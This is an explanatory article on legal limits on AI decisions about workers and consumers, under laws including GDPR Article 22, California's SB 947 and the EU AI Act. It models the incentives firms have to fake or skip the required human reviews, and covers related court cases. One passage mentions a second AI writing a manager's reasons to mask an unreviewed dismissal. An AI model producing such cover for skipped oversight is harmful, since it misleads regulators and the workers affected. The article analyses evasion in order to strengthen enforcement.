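# Regulatory arbitrage and mass non-compliance as threats to legal limits on AI decision-making

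## Legal limits on AI decisions and the ways firms escape them

A **legal limit on AI decisions** is a rule that forbids firms from leaving a class of decisions to AI, or allows it only on conditions such as human review, an audit or a notice. Several jurisdictions now have such limits for decisions about people, mostly those with large consequences for the person concerned, such as who gets hired or dismissed, or who gets a loan, a flat or an insurance policy. Most of the duties fall on the **deployer**, the firm that uses the system, and some on the vendor that supplies it.

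Suppose a call-centre company in California uses software to score its four hundred agents every week on attendance, call length and customer ratings, and to list the lowest scorers for dismissal. Under a state law that applies from 1 July 2027, the company may not dismiss anyone based on the list alone; a manager has to look into the case. A manager who listens to the recordings, reads the personnel file and is free to keep the agent on carries out an **effective review**, because she has the information, time, skill and authority to reach a different decision from the software's. A manager who approves forty dismissals in a morning without looking into them carries out a **nominal review**. Nominal review costs the company far less, and the two may look much the same in its records.

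### Three forms of limit

The oldest form of legal limit is a ban on relying solely on AI. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as dismissal does. The article is worded as an individual right, but European data protection authorities read it as a prohibition, which binds a firm whether or not anyone complains. A firm may fully automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes that necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human step in.

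California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, applies the same idea to the workplace. The legislation tracker GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the full statute. An employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the output or other material such as personnel files, peer reviews or witness interviews. The employer may not use the output if corroboration fails or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. An employer that dismisses an employee mainly because of a score must also tell them so in writing, and the employee can ask for a description of their data that the system used. The rules do not cover hiring, pay or promotion.

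The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that firms use to hire, promote, dismiss or monitor workers. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, disregarding or reversing its output, and stopping it. The vendor must design the system to allow this, and another article requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it. But Article 14 does not require a person to make each decision. The call-centre company could in principle satisfy it with a supervisor who monitors the scoring system as a whole and intervenes when something goes wrong. For a dismissal in Europe, the company would still have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR.

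New York City's Local Law 144 is more permissive. According to an article in the National Law Review, a legal news site, an employer may use an AI tool if it has the tool audited for bias every year, publishes the results, and tells candidates and employees that it uses the tool. The law does not require human review. It applies only to hiring and promotion, so it would not cover the call centre's dismissal list even if the company moved to New York City.

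Legislators also combine different forms of limit. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a deployer to give notice before it uses the technology, to explain the technology's role within thirty days of an adverse outcome, and to offer human review on request, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A deployer could cite that qualifier to avoid the cost of human review.

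### What applies in December 2026

Much of this law does not bind anyone yet.

| Law | What it asks of a deployer | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, subject to exceptions | In force; has applied since 25 May 2018 |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yearly bias audit, public results, notice | In force since January 2023; the city began to enforce it in July 2023 |
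| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | Notice to employees and applicants | In force since 1 October 2026, but the notice duties cover only tools deployed from 1 October 2027 |
| California, rules on automated decision-making technology | Notice, opt-out and access rights for significant decisions | Rules in force since 1 January 2026; these duties start on 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Notice, explanation, human review on request | Covers decisions from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |
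| California, SB 947 | No sole reliance on AI for discipline or dismissal; human corroboration; notice | Signed on 30 September 2026; operative on 1 July 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Human oversight, among other duties | Postponed to 2 December 2027 (stand-alone systems) and 2 August 2028 (systems in products) |
| Proposed amendment of the GDPR, Article 22 included | Depends on the final text | Not law; the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 |

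The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU changed the dates shortly before then. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Leaseurope (2026), the trade body of Europe's leasing companies, gives the new dates. The GDPR amendment is less advanced. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the position of the member states' governments, but at that point Parliament had yet to adopt its own, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), and talks between the Council, Parliament and Commission were still to come. Article 22 remains unchanged until they produce a text.

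In the United States, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) confirms that businesses got an extra year to comply with the rules on automated decisions. Colorado's start date is less certain. SB 26-189 replaces a broader state AI law, and a May note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), warned that a pending legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay the start.

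The way a statute sets its start date can create a loophole. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) puts the notice duty on a firm that "deploys" a tool on or after 1 October 2027, and defines deploying as putting the technology into use. A firm that starts using its scoring software in September 2027 could argue that the duty never applies to it. The argument may well fail, but Colorado's act rules it out by using the date of the decision, regardless of when the software was deployed.

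The same software can also be covered by one state's law but not another's. According to a comparison in the National Law Review (2026), California's privacy rules cover a technology only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, while Colorado's act applies if the output "materially influences" the decision and Connecticut's law if it is a "substantial factor". If the call centre's managers really do make the decisions but give the score significant weight, California's rules probably don't cover the company, but Colorado's act would.

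### Evasion, avoision, arbitrage and mass non-compliance

**Evasion** is breaking the law while hiding the breach or betting that no enforcer will find it. The call-centre company clearly breaks SB 947, and relies on nobody checking, if the software sends the dismissal letters and someone fills in a manager's name as reviewer afterwards.

**Avoision**, a blend of "avoidance" and "evasion", is conduct that keeps to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025), a study of how firms might respond to the EU AI Act, adds that the conduct must also benefit the firm, for instance by lowering the cost of compliance. The call centre could do this easily, because SB 947 lets the reviewer corroborate a decision with the same data that produced the score. A manager could claim to have corroborated a dismissal by confirming that the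 agent's calls lasted nine minutes on average, as the software recorded, even if nobody had asked whether nine-minute calls are a reason to dismiss anyone. A court might find this insufficient, and avoision carries that risk because it depends on how a judge will read the law's wording.

Yew and colleagues describe a bolder variant, the "human veneer". A firm places a person on top of its system, then argues that the system no longer has the autonomy required by the AI Act's definition of an AI system and so falls outside the Act altogether. The argument looks strained, since that definition expressly includes systems that produce recommendations. Their concern about the practice still holds, because people tend to rely too heavily on AI advice, so adding a person may not reduce the risk.

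**Regulatory arbitrage** means arranging a product, role, company or location so that lighter legal rules apply to substantially the same activity. The call-centre company could move the jobs to a state that has no such law, or it could try to replace its employees with independent contractors. Earlier versions of the bill, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), gave rights to notice and data to "workers" and covered "deactivation", the gig platforms' term for shutting someone out of the app. The final act gives those rights to "employees" and covers discipline and termination. Whether using contractors would work depends on who counts as an employee under California law, which applies strict tests. The change of wording is not evidence that firms will try it.

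Regulatory arbitrage can be lawful. A company may choose where it does business, and legislators create some exemptions because they want firms to use them. According to another article in the National Law Review, a business can use its software without coming under California's privacy rules on automated decisions if humans are sufficiently involved. A firm that hires competent reviewers for that reason has done what the regulator wanted. SB 947 likewise does not apply where a collective agreement expressly waives it and provides its own protection from algorithmic management. It would be odd to call that an escape if a union knowingly bargained for it. Cases are harder to judge when the legal label changes but agents are treated as before.

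**Mass non-compliance** occurs when violations are so common across an industry or territory that the enforcer can pursue only a small share of violators. California's Labor Commissioner can pursue one call centre that fakes its reviews. If most call centres in the state fake them, the commissioner can punish only a few, and a company that reviews honestly pays for hours of managers' time that its competitors save. Small enforcement budgets make this plausible. Colorado's act covers employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits, with exemptions, and only the attorney general can enforce its disclosure and review duties. For 2026–27 the legislature appropriated $46,190 for this work, assuming it would take an additional 0.4 of a full-time post.

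The remedy depends on which of these an enforcer faces. Inspections can expose a forged review. They do much less against avoision, where the firm is willing to show the inspector its files, so the legislator may have to change the rule.

### Firms that do not know, and rules that do not tell them

Some firms break these laws unintentionally. A personnel department may not know that the platform it rents includes a scoring feature, which is why a commentary on SB 947 in the National Law Review (2026) suggests that employers list their tools, including vendor products embedded in human-resources platforms, before July 2027. The summaries of the law that a busy manager is likely to read are also not always accurate. The summary at the top of GovBuddy's page lists the worker's consent as a requirement, but the statute below it contains no such condition. The National Law Review commentary describes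 one condition of the union waiver as protection against algorithmic "discrimination", but the act refers to algorithmic "management", which is much broader.

Even a careful reader cannot always tell what SB 947 requires. Its duties of corroboration and notice depend on whether the employer "primarily" relies on the software, but the act never defines the word, as the National Law Review notes. If the call centre's managers look at the score first, then at the file, and follow the score nine times in ten, they may have relied primarily on the score, or the score and the file may simply have agreed. The clause on the burden of proof adds to the confusion because it still refers to a "deactivation decision", apparently a leftover from earlier drafts.

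Colorado's act makes some allowance for honest mistakes. If the attorney general thinks a breach can be fixed, the firm gets a notice and sixty days to fix it before any enforcement action, but the attorney general can skip this step for firms that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The attorney general therefore has to work out why a review is missing, and a firm that evaded the law on purpose has an incentive to claim it was confused.

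No one knows how often firms will do any of this under the newest laws, because SB 947, Colorado's act and the AI Act's high-risk duties had not begun to bind deployers by December 2026. Writing in 2025, Yew and colleagues found little documentation of avoision under the AI Act and relied on precedents from other fields. They recount that seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals to get similar crops outside the rules when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, and that Japan killed some 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. These precedents make it plausible that deployers will also look for ways around the law, but they don't show how often. Article 22 and Local Law 144 have been in operation longer and can supply some direct evidence. For the other laws, the evidence has to come from older regulated fields, where the breaches may be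 quite different from a manager's failure to read a file and may be found in different ways.

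## Estimating what a firm gains by breaking the limit

A legislator can estimate how tempting a violation will be before any firm can commit one. The usual starting point is *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), in which the economist Gary Becker assumed that offenders weigh the gain from an offence against the punishment they expect. This assumption arguably fits firms better than individual offenders, because firms keep accounts.

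### The deterrence condition

Suppose a firm gains g from each violation. An enforcer detects and punishes the violation with probability p, and the sanction is F. The firm keeps g in any case and loses F with probability p, so a violation earns it g − p × F on average, while compliance earns it nothing extra. A firm that cares only about profit therefore complies when

p × F ≥ g.

The product p × F is the **expected penalty**. Dividing both sides of the condition by F gives the **break-even detection rate**, g / F, the probability of sanction at which violating stops being profitable. The condition assumes that the firm has a rough idea of p and that it minds a sure loss of $20 as much as a 4% chance of losing $500. A cautious firm would comply at a lower p, while one that has never heard of anyone paying a fine may act as if p were zero.

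Where the law requires a person to review an AI's decision, reviewers' wages are the easiest part of g to estimate. The cost of delay is harder to estimate. A call centre keeps paying an agent it wants to dismiss while the case waits for a manager, and a lender may lose the borrower to a faster lender. Review also limits how many cases a firm can decide unless it hires more reviewers.

The accuracy of human review can raise or lower g. A reviewer who stops the company from dismissing a good agent saves it the cost of recruiting and training a replacement, while one who overrules the software out of friendship costs the company money. If reviewers catch enough expensive mistakes, g is negative and the company would pay for review even if no law required it. But g includes only the company's own costs. A wrongly dismissed agent may lose her home, and that loss does not change g unless she sues.

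### A worked example

Suppose a company runs call centres across California and makes 10,000 disciplinary decisions a year with its scoring software. All the inputs in this example are assumptions. An effective review takes a manager 30 minutes, a manager's time costs $40 an hour, and the estimate leaves out delay, lost volume and accuracy. Review then costs $20 a decision, or $200,000 a year for 5,000 hours of work. If the statute sets a penalty of $500 for each violation, the break-even detection rate is $20 / $500, or 4%.

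How hard that is to reach depends on how violations are proved. If the Labor Commissioner has to prove them one by one, the commissioner must prove 400 a year against this company alone. With 25 proven violations, the company pays $12,500 and is still $187,500 better off, so it can treat the fines as a running cost. If a single inspection could establish the whole pattern, and a court would then impose $500 for each of the year's 10,000 decisions, the sanction would be $5 million. In theory, one inspection every twenty-five years would then deter the company equally well, but the managers who decide today may have left by the time it happens, and a company without $5 million can't pay the sanction.

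The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Gain per decision | Gain per year | Break-even detection rate | Violations to prove per year, one by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 | $200,000 | 4% | 400 |
| Review takes one hour | $40 | $400,000 | 8% | 800 |
| Review takes two hours, with interviews | $80 | $800,000 | 16% | 1,600 |
| Managers do a one-minute nominal review instead of skipping it | $19.33 | $193,333 | 3.9% | 387 |
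| Reviewers catch mistakes worth $10 a decision to the company | $10 | $100,000 | 2% | 200 |
| Cheaper AI leads the company to make 50,000 decisions | $20 | $1,000,000 | 4% | 2,000 |

The more thorough the review a law requires, the more a firm saves by skipping it, as the rows on longer reviews show. A stricter rule therefore needs more enforcement or larger penalties.

Nominal review costs so little that the company keeps about 97% of the saving. The company can also show an inspector a file with a manager's name on it, which presumably lowers p. A company that has decided to break the rule will therefore usually do better by faking the review than by skipping it.

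If the company uses the software whether or not a manager reviews the output, a lower software price doesn't affect g, and the break-even rate stays at 4%. But once another score costs almost nothing, the company may issue warnings for lapses that supervisors would have ignored, which increases the number of violations to prove. More accurate AI raises the break-even rate. Suppose reviewers used to catch mistakes worth $10 a decision, so that g was $10. If a new version of the software makes half as many mistakes, g rises to $15 and the break-even rate rises from 2% to 3%.

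The software's price matters directly where the law bans AI from the decision altogether. If a human decision costs $60 and the software's costs $5, a violation saves $55, and the break-even rate is 11%. If the software's cost falls to 50 cents, the rate rises to 11.9%. It can't go above 12%, because the firm can't save more than the $60 it would have spent on a human decision.

### Competition between firms

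The example so far has left out rivals. Suppose the company also has yearly revenue of $20 million and a profit of $1 million. Honest review costs it $200,000 a year, which is 1% of its revenue but a fifth of its profit. A rival that fakes its reviews can underbid it by that 1%. If the company loses a contract worth $100,000 a year in profit as a result, the yearly cost of compliance rises to $300,000, and the break-even rate rises from 4% to 6%.

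Complying puts a company at a disadvantage only if its rivals cheat. If every call centre in the state reviews honestly, they all bear the cost, their clients pay slightly more per call, and nobody loses a contract over it. A company's reasons to comply therefore depend partly on what it expects the others to do. They depend on this even more because each violator is less likely to be sanctioned when there are more violators.

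A wider version of this argument comes from Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, who hold that it becomes privately rational for firms to deploy AI without checking its work. They give every task a cost to automate and a cost to verify, meaning the cost of having a person check the result. The cost to automate falls as computing power grows. The cost to verify is

c = w × t / S,

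where w is the wage, t the time it takes to find out whether the output was right, and S the reviewer's stock of experience. A firm checks the output only if c is below B, the amount it is prepared to spend on verification. Tasks that are cheap to automate but cost more than B to verify fall into what the three economists call the "runaway risk zone". There the firm takes the saving and bets that its own losses from a failure will be smaller than the cost of checking. Other people bear the rest of the damage.

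This is close to Becker's condition, written with different symbols. If the call-centre company risks only fines by not checking, B is p × F. Verifying costs it $20 and B is $500 × p, so the two are equal when p is 4%. Catalini and colleagues accept the connection, since they argue that liability raises B by putting a price on failure.

Their model adds a reason to expect the gain from breaking the limit to grow. Reviewers gain experience by doing routine work, so if AI takes over that work, their experience (S) shrinks and verification takes longer. In the call-centre example, a manager with half the experience would need an hour instead of 30 minutes, and the break-even rate would double to 8%. The model also allows a second AI to do the checking at almost no cost, although it may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. Under a rule that requires a human reviewer, this shortcut would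 be a violation, and an easy one to commit because the second AI could write the manager's reasons for her.

The support for these steps is uneven. Catalini and colleagues model how verification falls behind automation, and how lost experience makes verification more expensive. But their core model takes w and B as given, so it shows what happens if firms' budgets for checking are too small, but doesn't derive that they will be. They argue in prose that competition pushes firms towards unchecked deployment, but the core model contains no rival firms. For measurement, they cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That fits the claim about lost experience, but it doesn't measure how often firms skip a check.

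*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the competitive claim more strongly, predicting that companies that maintain strict human oversight will be at a significant disadvantage and possibly unable to compete at all. That looks exaggerated in the call-centre example, since companies routinely survive cost differences of 1%. It is more plausible where speed decides who gets the business. If one lender answers in seconds and another needs half an hour for a human review, the slower lender may lose the customer, and the reviewer's $20 is then the smallest part of g.

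### Pressing the state to loosen the rule

A firm that finds a limit expensive can also try to get rid of it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the incentives that lead companies to replace people with AI will also lead them to use their growing economic power to influence states, and that this influence will help them gain more economic power. They base this on incentives and on precedents such as the tobacco industry's decades of pressure on policy and public opinion, but offer no model or measurements.

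The example's numbers make their claim believable. If 500 companies like the one above operate in the state, repealing the review duty would be worth $100 million a year to them in total, and none of them would risk a fine by asking for it. A single company would gain only $200,000 a year and would rather let the others pay for the campaign, a problem that trade associations exist partly to solve.

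European lobbying over the AI Act fits the pattern. Meyers (2025) recounts in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* that influential reports in 2024 took up businesses' complaints and urged simpler digital laws. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), who heads the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, called for the EU to remove extra costs for makers of high-tech machines and medical devices. Her article appeared in March, and in July the EU postponed the high-risk duties. The order of events makes the quality of the cost figures important, though it does not prove that the lobbying worked.

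### Estimates of what the AI Act costs

The €31 billion figure had circulated since 2021, when the Act was still a proposal. Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, also predicted that the Act would reduce investment in AI by almost 20%, and that a small business with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, about 40% of its profits. Mueller worked at the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry.

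Mueller took his inputs from a study by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies for the European Commission. In that study, compliance raised the cost of an AI system by up to 17%. CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that this percentage applies only to high-risk systems, and in full only to companies that had been doing nothing the law would require. Mueller had probably applied it to all investment in AI. CEPS assumed that 10% of systems would be high-risk. If those systems also account for a tenth of spending, his €31 billion estimate falls to about €3 billion, even before subtracting the compliance work companies already do.

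The €400,000 seems to combine the cost of setting up a quality management system, the documented procedures by which a company controls how it designs and tests its products, with the cost of maintaining it for a year. CEPS had estimated that setting one up would cost between €193,000 and €330,000 and maintaining it €71,400 a year. The top of the range plus one year's maintenance comes to €401,400. A company that already has such a system would pay much less, and the draft Act required only vendors to have one.

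ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Mueller defended his number, saying it properly included the quality management system. Commission staff answered that counting the system would be "misleading" because most companies that make AI systems already have one. Mueller also said that the dispute depended on how many systems would be high-risk. He had a point, because the 10% figure was an assumption, and CEPS conceded that researchers could reasonably challenge it. Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* discusses the Center's analysis and also criticises the Commission's.

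Yew and colleagues still give both figures, 17% and €400,000, as reasons to expect avoision. Their source for the 17% is the note in which CEPS complained that the figure was being misused. They word that claim carefully, applying the percentage only to affected systems and calling it a maximum, but the €400,000 figure deserves less trust.

Even the sound version of these estimates doesn't give g for the call-centre company. The estimates are forecasts about a draft law, and their largest item is a vendor's cost of setting up procedures, whereas the company saves money when its managers don't read files. The two costs also create different incentives. A vendor pays for a quality management system once, however many decisions its customers make, so it gains most by keeping its product out of the high-risk category. A deployer pays for review with every decision, so it gains by shortening each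 review.

Yew and colleagues point out that the Act's heavy fines give firms a reason to follow its letter while looking for ways to avoid the cost of compliance. The deterrence condition explains why, since a large F makes an open breach expensive even when p is small. But a firm with an arguable reading of the law may never pay F, because a court might agree with it.

### Why firms comply when fines are too small

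Taken literally, the condition predicts that every company in the example breaks the rule as soon as p falls below 4%. Real firms can lose more than the fines. A bank that hires the call centre may require it by contract to comply with employment law. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the bank finds out about faked reviews and leaves, which would reduce the company's profit by $500,000. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, or $5 a decision, so expected fines have to make up only the remaining $15 and the break-even rate drops to 3%.

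Reputation works the same way and has the same weakness, which is that somebody outside the company has to find out. The bank may not look hard, because it wants short queues and low prices and has little stake in how the call centre dismisses people.

Insurers have a direct interest in the answer because they pay if a dismissed agent wins a lawsuit that their policy covers. They could charge more to companies that cannot show real reviews. But Catalini and colleagues argue that insurers can price the risks of AI only once there are standard incident reports and auditable records. They also expect customers to pay for AI output that somebody competent has verified and stands behind, which would make honest review a selling point. That may happen in medicine or finance, where mistakes harm the customer, but it seems less likely where they harm an employee.

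Professional duty and a belief that the rule is fair can lead people to comply even when nobody would find out if they didn't. A personnel manager may refuse to sign a dismissal she hasn't looked into because she thinks looking into it is her job. But a manager whose bonus depends on the number of cases she closes gains from skipping reviews, even if her company wants them done properly. The company saves nothing, because it pays her wage either way, and it may not know that it is breaking the law. Catalini and colleagues cite the management scholar Ethan Mollick's observation that many employees use AI secretly, and link it to performance measures that rarely capture the work of checking.

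Field research on environmental law suggests that motives other than fear of fines have a substantial effect on compliance. In *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (2005), Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan surveyed 233 US firms about penalties against other companies. Only 42% could identify the prominent case the researchers had chosen for their industry, but 89% could recall some enforcement action, and 63% said they had taken steps on their own compliance after hearing of one. The researchers concluded that most of the firms were already complying for other reasons, and that news of a penalty mainly reassured them that they were not foolish to do so. Winter and May, in *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (2001), found that a sense of duty and social pressure influenced Danish farmers' compliance as much as calculation did, and that whether the farmers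 knew the rules also mattered a great deal.

These results are evidence against treating the 4% as a prediction about all firms, but they are harder to apply to AI. A factory's neighbours can often see or smell a discharge, and environmental inspectors had been visiting firms for decades by the time of these surveys. A duty to review an algorithm's output is new, and managers may regard it as paperwork. Researchers running a comparable survey of deployers would have to ask how much they would spend on honest review if nobody checked.

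Even an approximate answer would matter. At a detection rate of 1%, the expected penalty in the example is $5, so a company complies with the 30-minute rule if its other motives for complying are worth at least $15 a decision to it. Under a rule that takes two hours to satisfy, they would have to be worth at least $75. A company that thinks of itself as law-abiding might well accept the 30-minute rule but start looking for shortcuts under the two-hour one.

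## Writing a human-review rule that a nominal reviewer cannot satisfy

The cheapest way around a human-review rule is to leave the AI's decision unchanged and pay someone to approve it. In the worked example, one-minute approvals saved the call-centre company almost as much as skipping review, and they put a manager's name in every file. Whether these approvals comply depends on a few words in the rule and how courts interpret them.

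In the best-known case, ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests Cigna accepted for it, and the doctors signed off on the mismatches in groups. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete, saying that the software does simple matching, is not AI, and speeds up payment for routine procedures. Patients sued in a federal court in California, and in March 2025 a judge let part of their case go ahead. That ruling considered only whether the allegations would break the law if they were true, so it did not settle how long the doctors spent on each request.

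### Four wordings and how a firm gets round them

Read literally, a rule against relying "solely" on AI, such as Article 22 of the GDPR, stops applying as soon as a person does anything at all. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) expect that most AI systems in use will fall outside Article 22 for this reason, and that the public may learn little about what the people involved do. They call it "humanwashing" when a firm advertises a "human in the loop" to make a system look safe without explaining what the human contributes.

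The phrase "primarily relies" in California's SB 947 covers more than fully automated decisions, because a firm can rely primarily on a score even if a manager takes part. But applying the phrase depends on how much weight the manager gave the score, and the firm writes the records that show this.

New York City's Local Law 144 covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Under the city's implementing rules, a tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer that bases half of each candidate's score on the tool and half on an interview could therefore argue that the law does not apply. Yet if the interviewers give everyone a 7 or an 8 while the tool's scores run from 1 to 10, the tool will largely determine who gets the job.

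Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a person be "able to override" the output, but that person may never use this power. US law relies on a related idea when it exempts some medical software whose recommendations a clinician can review independently. *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article on the World Economic Forum's website, proposes that such rules require a demonstrated ability to override the system, because a reviewer's presence alone proves little.

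| Wording | Cheapest way round it | Addition that would block it |
|---|---|---|
| "Solely" | Have a person approve each output | Count only reviewers who examine the case and can decide otherwise |
| "Primarily relies" | Record the score as one factor among several | Apply the duty whenever the output is used in the decision |
| "Substantially assist or replace" | Give another criterion the same weight on paper | Measure how far the output determines the results |
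| "Able to override" | Give managers a reject button that they never press | Require evidence that reviewers reject wrong outputs |

### SB 947 step by step

Suppose the call centre's software puts an agent on the dismissal list. If the company dismisses her because of the list alone, it breaks the ban on sole reliance. If a manager takes part but the company still relies primarily on the score, the duty of corroboration applies. If the company relies primarily on something else, such as a recording in which she swears at a customer, that duty does not apply, even if the score first drew attention to her.

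Under the statute as CalMatters reproduces it, once someone has shown that the company used the software in the decision, the company must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the output or that it complied with the rules on review and notice. This is probably the act's best protection against nominal review, because the enforcer does not have to prove what the manager was thinking. It also gives companies a reason to prepare their files. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *California’s “No Robo Bosses Act” Is Now Law* (2026) advises employers to keep records showing that human judgment was the real basis of a decision. This is sound advice for honest employers, but the same records can be produced dishonestly with a template.

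The corroboration duty has gaps. The company must "direct" a person to corroborate, so it might argue that giving the instruction was enough. The ban on using a misleading score depends on the reviewer's conclusion, and a manager who never opened the file has not reached one. The reviewer may also rely on the same data that the software used. Crowell & Moring nevertheless say that rubber-stamping will not satisfy the act and that the reviewer must, in the firm's word, "genuinely" corroborate the decision. A court could reach the same result from the ordinary meaning of "corroborate", which is to support a claim with evidence, but no court has interpreted the act yet. The firm expects most early disputes to be about "primarily relies".

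California's legislators considered stricter wording. One earlier version of the bill, summarised in a legislative analysis of SB 947, required an independent investigation whenever an employer used the output "to assist" in the decision, and required the reviewer to compile supporting information. The June 2026 version, analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, required the investigation only when an employer relied primarily on the output. The final act kept that narrower condition but replaced the investigation with corroboration.

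Supporters of the bill cited a ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers said they used AI for critical decisions about workers, and a fifth of those said they let it make final decisions without human input. That would be 12% of all managers, though the figures are self-reported. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce replied that the bill covered even low-risk uses and that any misstep would bring costly litigation. They had a point about the earlier trigger, "to assist", under which a supervisor who glanced at an attendance chart before issuing a warning might have had to open an investigation. That is a reason to exempt minor warnings, but it does not explain why the review of a dismissal should be weaker. Changing a single "or" to "and" would have helped, by requiring the reviewer to use both the software's data and some other evidence, such as a recording or an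 interview.

### How European courts read "solely"

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about a credit score in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders an estimate of how likely a person is to repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA outlined its method, withheld the weighting as a trade secret, and said its customers made the decisions.

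The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) rejected that defence and found that scoring can meet every condition of Article 22. The judges held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. Software alone calculated the score, and the effect was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was poor. A score on which a lender "draws strongly" can therefore itself be an automated decision. This makes the loan officer's signature much less useful to the agency, because the officer signs only after that decision has been made.

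The judges expressed concern about circumvention. If the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would escape Article 22, and the applicant could not get an explanation from the bank, which generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The CJEU also confirmed the data protection authorities' view that Article 22 is a prohibition. In a later case about the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided in February 2025, the court held that people are entitled to an explanation of how the company actually used their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must let an authority or court weigh the claim.

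The SCHUFA ruling is narrower than it first looks. According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, it is unclear whether a score is a decision, and the court relied on the German court's description of how banks behave. Another lender could dispute that description, and the judgment sets no percentage at which a lender draws "strongly" on a score. The case also concerned a score that one company supplied to another. If a European call centre rents its scores from a vendor and its managers almost always follow them, the vendor may be making Article 22 decisions about the agents. If the call centre calculates the scores itself, the worry that nobody can explain them is weaker, but the court's reasoning about their influence still seems to apply.

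In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The drivers lost significant income and Uber had no personal contact with them, according to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*. Uber argued that people had been involved in the decisions, but the court found that these human reviews were only a symbolic act, as Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* likewise describes the decisions as based solely on automated processing. WageIndicator's summary says instead that the human intervention was meaningful, but the other two sources contradict it and it is probably mistaken. On Eurofound's and BDK Advokati's accounts, a firm has to show what its reviewer did, because naming one does not stop a decision from being based "solely" on automated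 processing.

The Uber and Ola cases also show how a rule can fail before the question of review arises. According to EU Law Analysis (2021), the lower court held in 2021 that the drivers had not shown that Uber's matching of drivers with passengers affected them significantly. It took the same view of the earning profiles, detection of irregularities and assignment of trips at Ola, another ride-hailing company, but not of Ola's automatic penalties and deductions. The drivers appealed, and Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the appeal court largely granted their requests for information about both companies' algorithms. SB 947 explicitly names dismissals, so an employee need not prove that losing her job affected her significantly.

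The drivers did not get their explanations immediately after winning. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with the ruling in the case of two drivers, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* by their union, ADCU. The Dutch data protection authority then fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 over automated deactivations, as Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026) reports. The authority found no meaningful human intervention in deactivations between 2018 and 2022, according to *A computer cut off their income* by the compliance-training company VinciWorks. Uber says its policies include human review and plans to appeal. The authority's case began with a complaint on behalf of French drivers, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, and the fine came about eight years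 after the earliest deactivations.

The claimants in a collective claim described in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* allege that Uber breaches Article 22 when its software sets drivers' fares and allocates rides without human intervention. Their claim would extend the argument to pay. If they win, a firm could need a legal exception or effective review for thousands of small decisions an hour, too many for a manager to examine individually.

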